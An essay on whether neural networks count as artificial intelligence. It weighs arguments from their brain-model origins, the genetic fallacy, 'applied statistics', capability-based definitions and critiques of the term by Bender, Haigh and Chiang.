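Neural networks before 1956 were mostly models of the brain, though ADALINE and much of the later work were not. But being a model of the brain doesn't make a network AI. Rochester's simulation of Hebb's cell assemblies was a brain model by any standard, yet it did no task that takes intelligence. It tested a theory about brains, as a simulated storm tests a theory about weather without producing rain.

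Russell and Norvig say that early AI researchers often confused the two kinds of claim. An author would argue that an algorithm did well at a task and was therefore a good model of how people do it, or the reverse. Modern authors separate the two, and Russell and Norvig think that both AI and the study of human thinking have developed faster as a result.

Today's networks are also less closely related to the early ones than they seem. Both use weighted sums and nonlinear units, but today's are not meant to explain brains, and the argument depends on that shared purpose.

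A defender could argue that neural networks are AI without appealing to the brain, because the Dartmouth proposal listed neuron nets as part of AI. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that AI properly means symbolic programs and that neural networks are latecomers. But being on the list doesn't make a subject part of AI now, because the list also included a "theory of the size of a calculation", meaning a theory of how much work it takes to solve a problem. That subject grew into computational complexity theory, which hardly anyone calls AI.

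The brain gives people a reason to try neural networks, because it shows that a network of cells can be intelligent. This is part of why Hinton kept working on them when they were out of favor. But the brain doesn't show that any particular artificial network is intelligent.

### "Their builder said they weren't AI, so the label is a mistake"

A critic of calling neural networks AI can quote Rosenblatt, who called the perceptron a brain model and said that his programme wasn't mainly about inventing devices for artificial intelligence. To conclude that people are wrong to call today's networks AI, the critic must also assume that a builder's description settles what a thing is, and that the description applies to later systems developed from it.

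Rosenblatt's words don't quite support the critic. He was describing his own purpose, and he told inventors of AI systems that they were welcome to use his principles. Even if he had flatly denied that perceptrons were or could ever become AI, that wouldn't settle the matter, because builders' descriptions don't settle such questions in other cases. Newell and Simon avoided the name "artificial intelligence" for years. If a builder's choice of words were decisive, their program that proved theorems in logic wouldn't have been AI. Linnainmaa described the backward calculation in backpropagation as a way to track rounding errors, and nobody thinks engineers misuse it when they train networks with it.

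It's also unclear why Rosenblatt, rather than another builder, should decide whether neural networks are AI. Turing wanted his random networks to help explain how machines could become intelligent. Minsky had built a neural network, and Rochester had simulated one, before they signed the proposal that gave AI its name.

Another problem with the argument is that if Rosenblatt's authority means a language model isn't AI, it equally means a language model is a brain model. Most critics of the "AI" label would object to that description much more.

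Rosenblatt's statement counts against the common story that the perceptron was a failed early attempt at AI. He wanted it to explain memory and perception, so historians should judge it by how well it did that.

### Origins and natures

Both arguments infer what neural networks are from where they came from. Philosophers call this mistake the *genetic fallacy*, where "genetic" refers to genesis, not genes. According to Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002), the term probably dates from the 1920s or 1930s. Some writers use it for confusing a thing's origins with its nature, but it now more often means judging a belief by how someone came to hold it. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of dismissing a senator's reasons because she got the idea from a dream.

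*Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives a more serious example. Nazi Germany was the first country to pass a public smoking ban, and German scientists were among the first to link smoking to cancer. When other countries considered bans much later, the tobacco industry publicized this history. But who first banned smoking has no bearing on whether smoke harms the people who breathe it.

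Klement explains the mistake by pointing out that a belief's truth depends on its content. If the cat is on the mat, the belief that it is there is true, whoever holds it and for whatever reason. He argues that origins can still be good evidence. If someone formed the belief by looking at the mat in daylight from a few feet away, it is probably true, because beliefs formed that way usually are. It is much harder to show that a belief is false from its origin. A toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random is a bad source of beliefs, but about half its answers are right. Learning that a belief came from the toy takes away a reason for holding it without showing that it is false.

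Klement writes about beliefs, but his reasoning can be adapted to machines. A defender of the label might say that machines modelled on the brain usually turn out to be intelligent, so a neural network probably is. The form of that argument is fine, but the track record doesn't support it. Most of the brain models of the 1950s did nothing intelligent, and networks became capable while engineers were paying less attention to neuroscience. The critic is in a worse position, because they would need to show that machines whose builders weren't aiming at AI rarely turn out to be AI, and nobody has shown that. I. J. Good guessed that a builder might copy the brain and get an intelligent machine without understanding it, and it would be strange to rule that out by definition.

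Klement notes that on many current theories of meaning, a word's history helps to determine what it refers to. Perhaps "artificial intelligence" refers to whatever the people at Dartmouth applied the term to. This doesn't help the critic of neural networks, because the Dartmouth proposers applied it to neural networks, among other things, but it doesn't help the defender much either, because a word's reference can change. The philosopher Gareth Evans used the example of "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied the name to the island. His mistake became standard usage, so people who call the island Madagascar today are right.

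### When origins do matter

Readers of the early papers need to know this history because the terms have changed meaning. When Rosenblatt called his position "connectionist" in 1958, he meant that memories consist of altered connections rather than stored images. By the late 1980s the word named a school of thought about the mind. A search for early AI that relies on the phrase "artificial intelligence" will miss much of what Newell and Simon wrote in the 1950s. Readers who assume that every early perceptron paper was an attempt at AI will also judge some of them by the wrong standard.

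The history also helps check what people infer from the word "neural". Many people who hear that a chatbot runs on a neural network take this as a sign that it learns, or even thinks, somewhat as a brain does. In his column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh complains that describing the Mark I perceptron's adjustable weights in the language of neurons implied a direct parallel with how brains work.

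The name "neural network" comes from a 1943 theory, and engineers kept it while replacing most of the theory's claims about nerves. They would presumably have kept it whether or not the results resembled brains, so the name is not evidence of a resemblance. This argument relies on the name's origin, but it isn't a fallacy, because it only removes a bad reason for believing in the resemblance. Whether networks do resemble brains is a question for researchers who compare them with brain recordings.

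People have also compared the nervous system to machines. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for an Oxford encyclopedia, recalls that Descartes used hydraulic machinery, Herbert Spencer used a piano, and in the twentieth century the favourite was telephone wiring. The computer is the latest of these comparisons. Someone who finds it obvious that the brain is a kind of computer, and then that a neural network is a kind of brain, may be relying on the same metaphor both times.

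The science fiction writer Ted Chiang has the same worry about verbs. Gruber (2023) quotes a report of his *Financial Times* interview, in which he objects that words such as "learn", "understand" and "know" make people see sparks of sentience where there are none. The history partly supports him on "learn". Hebb and Rosenblatt used the word because they wanted to explain how animals learn. Russell and Norvig describe machine learning as the study of how systems improve their performance with experience, which a spam filter can do without anyone supposing that it learns as a rat does.

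### "The tie to the brain has gone, so they are only statistics"

Chiang also proposed a replacement for the term "artificial intelligence". An argument for it that draws on the history would go as follows:

- Neural networks counted as AI because they imitated the brain.
- Engineers have stopped imitating the brain.
- What remains is fitting functions to data, which is statistics.
- Therefore, neural networks are statistics and not AI.

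Neural networks' place in AI never depended on imitating brains, so they couldn't lose it by stopping. The Dartmouth proposers were interested in neurons because they wanted to know how to arrange them to form concepts, and AlexNet won people over by labelling photographs.

Chiang's own argument is better, because it doesn't mention the brain. In the passage Grimmett quotes from the same interview, he repeats a joke that artificial intelligence was "a poor choice of words in 1954", though the term dates from 1955. He says a different phrase might have avoided much of today's confusion, and he would choose "applied statistics". He finds it "genuinely amazing" what statistical analysis of a large body of text can produce, but he doesn't think this makes the tools intelligent. He suspects people avoid the more precise name because it isn't as sexy.

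Haigh agrees with much of this in Communications of the ACM. He accepts that "AI" has always been a fuzzy term that people use to market particular technologies, and that most current systems work by modelling the statistics of large datasets. But he objects that the approaches that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s did not use statistics or probability at all. A program that proves theorems, or an expert system with a few hundred hand-written rules, isn't applied statistics, so Chiang's phrase couldn't have been the right name for the field in the 1950s. "Applied statistics" is still an accurate, though incomplete, description of how today's networks learn, since training a network by squared error is a case of maximum likelihood.

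It still doesn't follow that neural networks are *not AI*. In the 1980s, Judea Pearl rebuilt part of AI on probability, using networks that update their degrees of belief as evidence comes in. Researchers in both the logical and the neural network camps soon adopted probabilistic methods, and in 2011 Pearl won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for this work. Nobody concluded that he had left AI for statistics. Russell and Norvig point out that a decision rule in statistics, which minimises a loss, follows the same general scheme as their rational agent, as do methods in economics and control theory. A system can be both statistics and AI, because the first term describes its method and the second its aim.

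Pearl has criticised current approaches as "just fitting a curve to data". He is concerned with causes, and with whether a system that only fits data can reason about what would happen if someone intervened, not with whether curve fitting is the wrong academic subject. That is a claim about what such systems can do, and people can test it by giving them problems that require this kind of reasoning.

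### "What a system does decides"

The remaining argument leaves origins out altogether:

- "AI" names an aim, which is to make machines do things that take intelligence when people do them.
- A system that does such things well enough is therefore AI, whatever its history.
- Some neural networks do.
- Therefore, those networks are AI.

This fits the definitions better than the alternatives do. The Dartmouth proposers listed things they wanted machines to do. Another textbook, *Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines AI as the study of agents that act intelligently and states that "we judge an agent by its actions".

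Some neural networks now solve problems that by the standard of 1955 were reserved for humans, including some that very few humans can solve. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. That score would have earned a human contestant a silver medal. A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard.

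A sceptic can object that people are poor judges of machines. The standard example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. It turned a user's statements into questions by swapping pronouns and adding stock phrases, so that "You hate me" became "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it, though he had thought that anyone who saw the rules would realise the program understood nothing. Bender argues that people make sense of language by reflexively imagining a mind behind it, even when there is none. Modern chatbots are far more complex, but she holds that they too only manipulate the form of language.

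This is a good objection to judging a system by how its conversation feels, but it has much less force against the Olympiad results. AlphaProof writes its proofs in the language of Lean, a program that checks each step by fixed rules, so a proof can't pass just by sounding fluent. A correct proof doesn't show that the network understands mathematics as the human contestants do, or that it has conscious experience, but none of the four definitions requires either.

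It is harder to decide which abilities count. Bender asks whether a system is AI if it can do *something* that previously only people could do, or only if it can do *anything* that people can. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook defined AI as getting computers to do things that people, for the moment, do better. By that definition, a program stops counting as AI once it matches people at its task. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that "intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", as Haigh quotes in Communications of the ACM. If we took this seriously, no existing machine could be AI, so the definition couldn't help us sort the machines we have.

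Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who are critical of much that companies sell as AI, suggest more stable criteria, which Bender summarises:

- A person would need creative effort or training to do the task.
- The developer didn't specify the behaviour directly in code, and it emerged indirectly, for instance from examples or from a search.
- The system makes decisions with some autonomy and can adapt to its surroundings.

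A current language model meets all of these. The hand-wired net fails the second, because its designer chose every connection. Linear regression is still borderline, since its behaviour comes from examples but it can't do much with them.

These criteria apply to individual systems, and not every neural network meets them. Two threshold units can form a neural network that computes exclusive OR, but that doesn't take much intelligence. "Neural networks are AI" is true if it means that they are one of the techniques AI researchers study and use, but false if it means that every network is AI.

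### The case against the label

Some critics would accept most of this and still want people to stop using the term "AI". Bender objects that it doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies and never has. People apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, recommend products, match faces and generate text, and also to systems that supposedly detect criminals from photographs. She says these are separate systems, each built for its own purpose, even if some have similar components. Using one name for them suggests that a single technology can do all these tasks, and therefore that it can learn as flexibly as a person.

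She thinks this benefits sellers. Chatbots impress people, who imagine a mind behind the words, and the shared name helps quite different products seem impressive too. Global investment in AI was $252.3 billion in 2024. In her account, the term was already marketing in 1955, when it made a mixed set of problems appeal to a funder.

She argues that attempts to define the term fail because they rely on human intelligence. She calls this an ill-defined concept whose history involves race science and the idea that one number can measure a person's mental ability.

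Bender is most concerned that the word obscures who is responsible. By one estimate she cites, about 80% of the work in a machine learning product goes into preparing data, and much of that work is very poorly paid. Calling the result "intelligent" hides those workers, as well as the people who ought to answer for decisions. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister announced that a chatbot named Diella would be a cabinet minister and decide public tenders, with the stated aim of avoiding corruption. Bender replies that if such decisions require judgement, elected officials are shirking a duty by handing them over. A government would probably not appoint something called "applied statistics" to its cabinet, so she seems to be right that the word matters here.

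Haigh's 2025 column treats AI as a *brand*. In a table comparing AI in the twentieth and twenty-first centuries, he notes that the methods changed almost completely, from hand-written rules to systems that train themselves on masses of data. But AI kept its hype, its need for the fastest computers, its "arbitrary collection of technologies" and its loose connection to human thought. He also quotes Wooldridge, who wrote that the internet chatbots of the time, with their canned scripts, "are not AI". A few years later, most users and investors used the term to mean chatbots.

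Haigh's strongest point is about what customers expect. The intelligent computers of science fiction are strictly rational and get their facts right. People expected the same of ChatGPT, but the original version produced plausible sentences without looking anything up. A lawyer, Steven Schwartz, filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the other side challenged him, he asked it for copies of the decisions, and it invented those too. Haigh tested it himself on the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show contestant does better by switching doors. He changed a word or two to make six versions in which switching doesn't help. ChatGPT recommended switching every time, even when the host had already opened a door to reveal the car.

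### What a defender can answer

Part of Bender's case is itself an argument from origins. Even if McCarthy did choose the name to please a funder, it doesn't follow that the name means nothing seventy years later. Many fields got their names for similar reasons. Her claim that the term still covers unrelated things is separate and has to be judged on present evidence.

That evidence is mixed. Her list treats translation and text generation as separate technologies, but a single language model now does both, and many of these models can also write code and answer questions about a photograph. She is still right about other items, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, which is mostly done by specialised systems. Haigh's Monty Hall results showed that a chatbot of 2024 could explain a wrong answer fluently, but they are weak evidence about the stronger models that came later.

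Even if we accepted all this, the term "AI" would still be loose. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the trouble a loose term can cause with an example that Dahlgren repeats in *AI is not AI is not AI*. In a world where "vehicle" is the only word for cars, buses, bikes and spacecraft, people argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment without noticing that one side means bikes and the other means trucks. When rockets get faster, people call their car dealers to ask about the new models.

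The example supports the critics, because the confusion is real and harmful. It also shows the limits of their case, because trucks and bikes in that world are both vehicles. People there could clear up the confusion by saying which kind of vehicle they mean, but not by insisting that trucks aren't vehicles. Bender herself says that "AI" names a research field, with its own conferences and journals, whose members have tried both symbolic and statistical methods on a recognisable set of problems. Shared problems can hold a field together even when its methods have little in common, as in medicine, which includes both surgery and vaccination.

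She could reply that a field's name doesn't automatically suit its products, and that a person can accept "AI research" while objecting to "an AI". This is fair, and the confusion over the EU's guidelines shows how hard it is to decide which products count as AI. But the hard cases were regression, hand-written rules and very simple learners. A current language model meets every definition in the table, so those cases are no reason to exclude it.

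Usage can also change without anyone making an error. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living, and people later began to use the word for machines. Similarly, a student in 1983 who thought that AI meant search and logic had understood the textbooks of the day, and someone who now uses "AI" mainly for neural networks is following current usage.

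The critics' best evidence, though, is that a correct term can still mislead. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, defended the term in *It’s OK to call it Artificial Intelligence* (Willison, 2024), while granting the objection that the systems aren't "intelligent". Two days later, in *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence*, he rightly apologised for having called the dispute unhelpful. Schwartz's trouble came from what he expected an artificial intelligence to know, and no definition would have warned him. He needed someone to tell him that the program wrote likely sentences and didn't check them.
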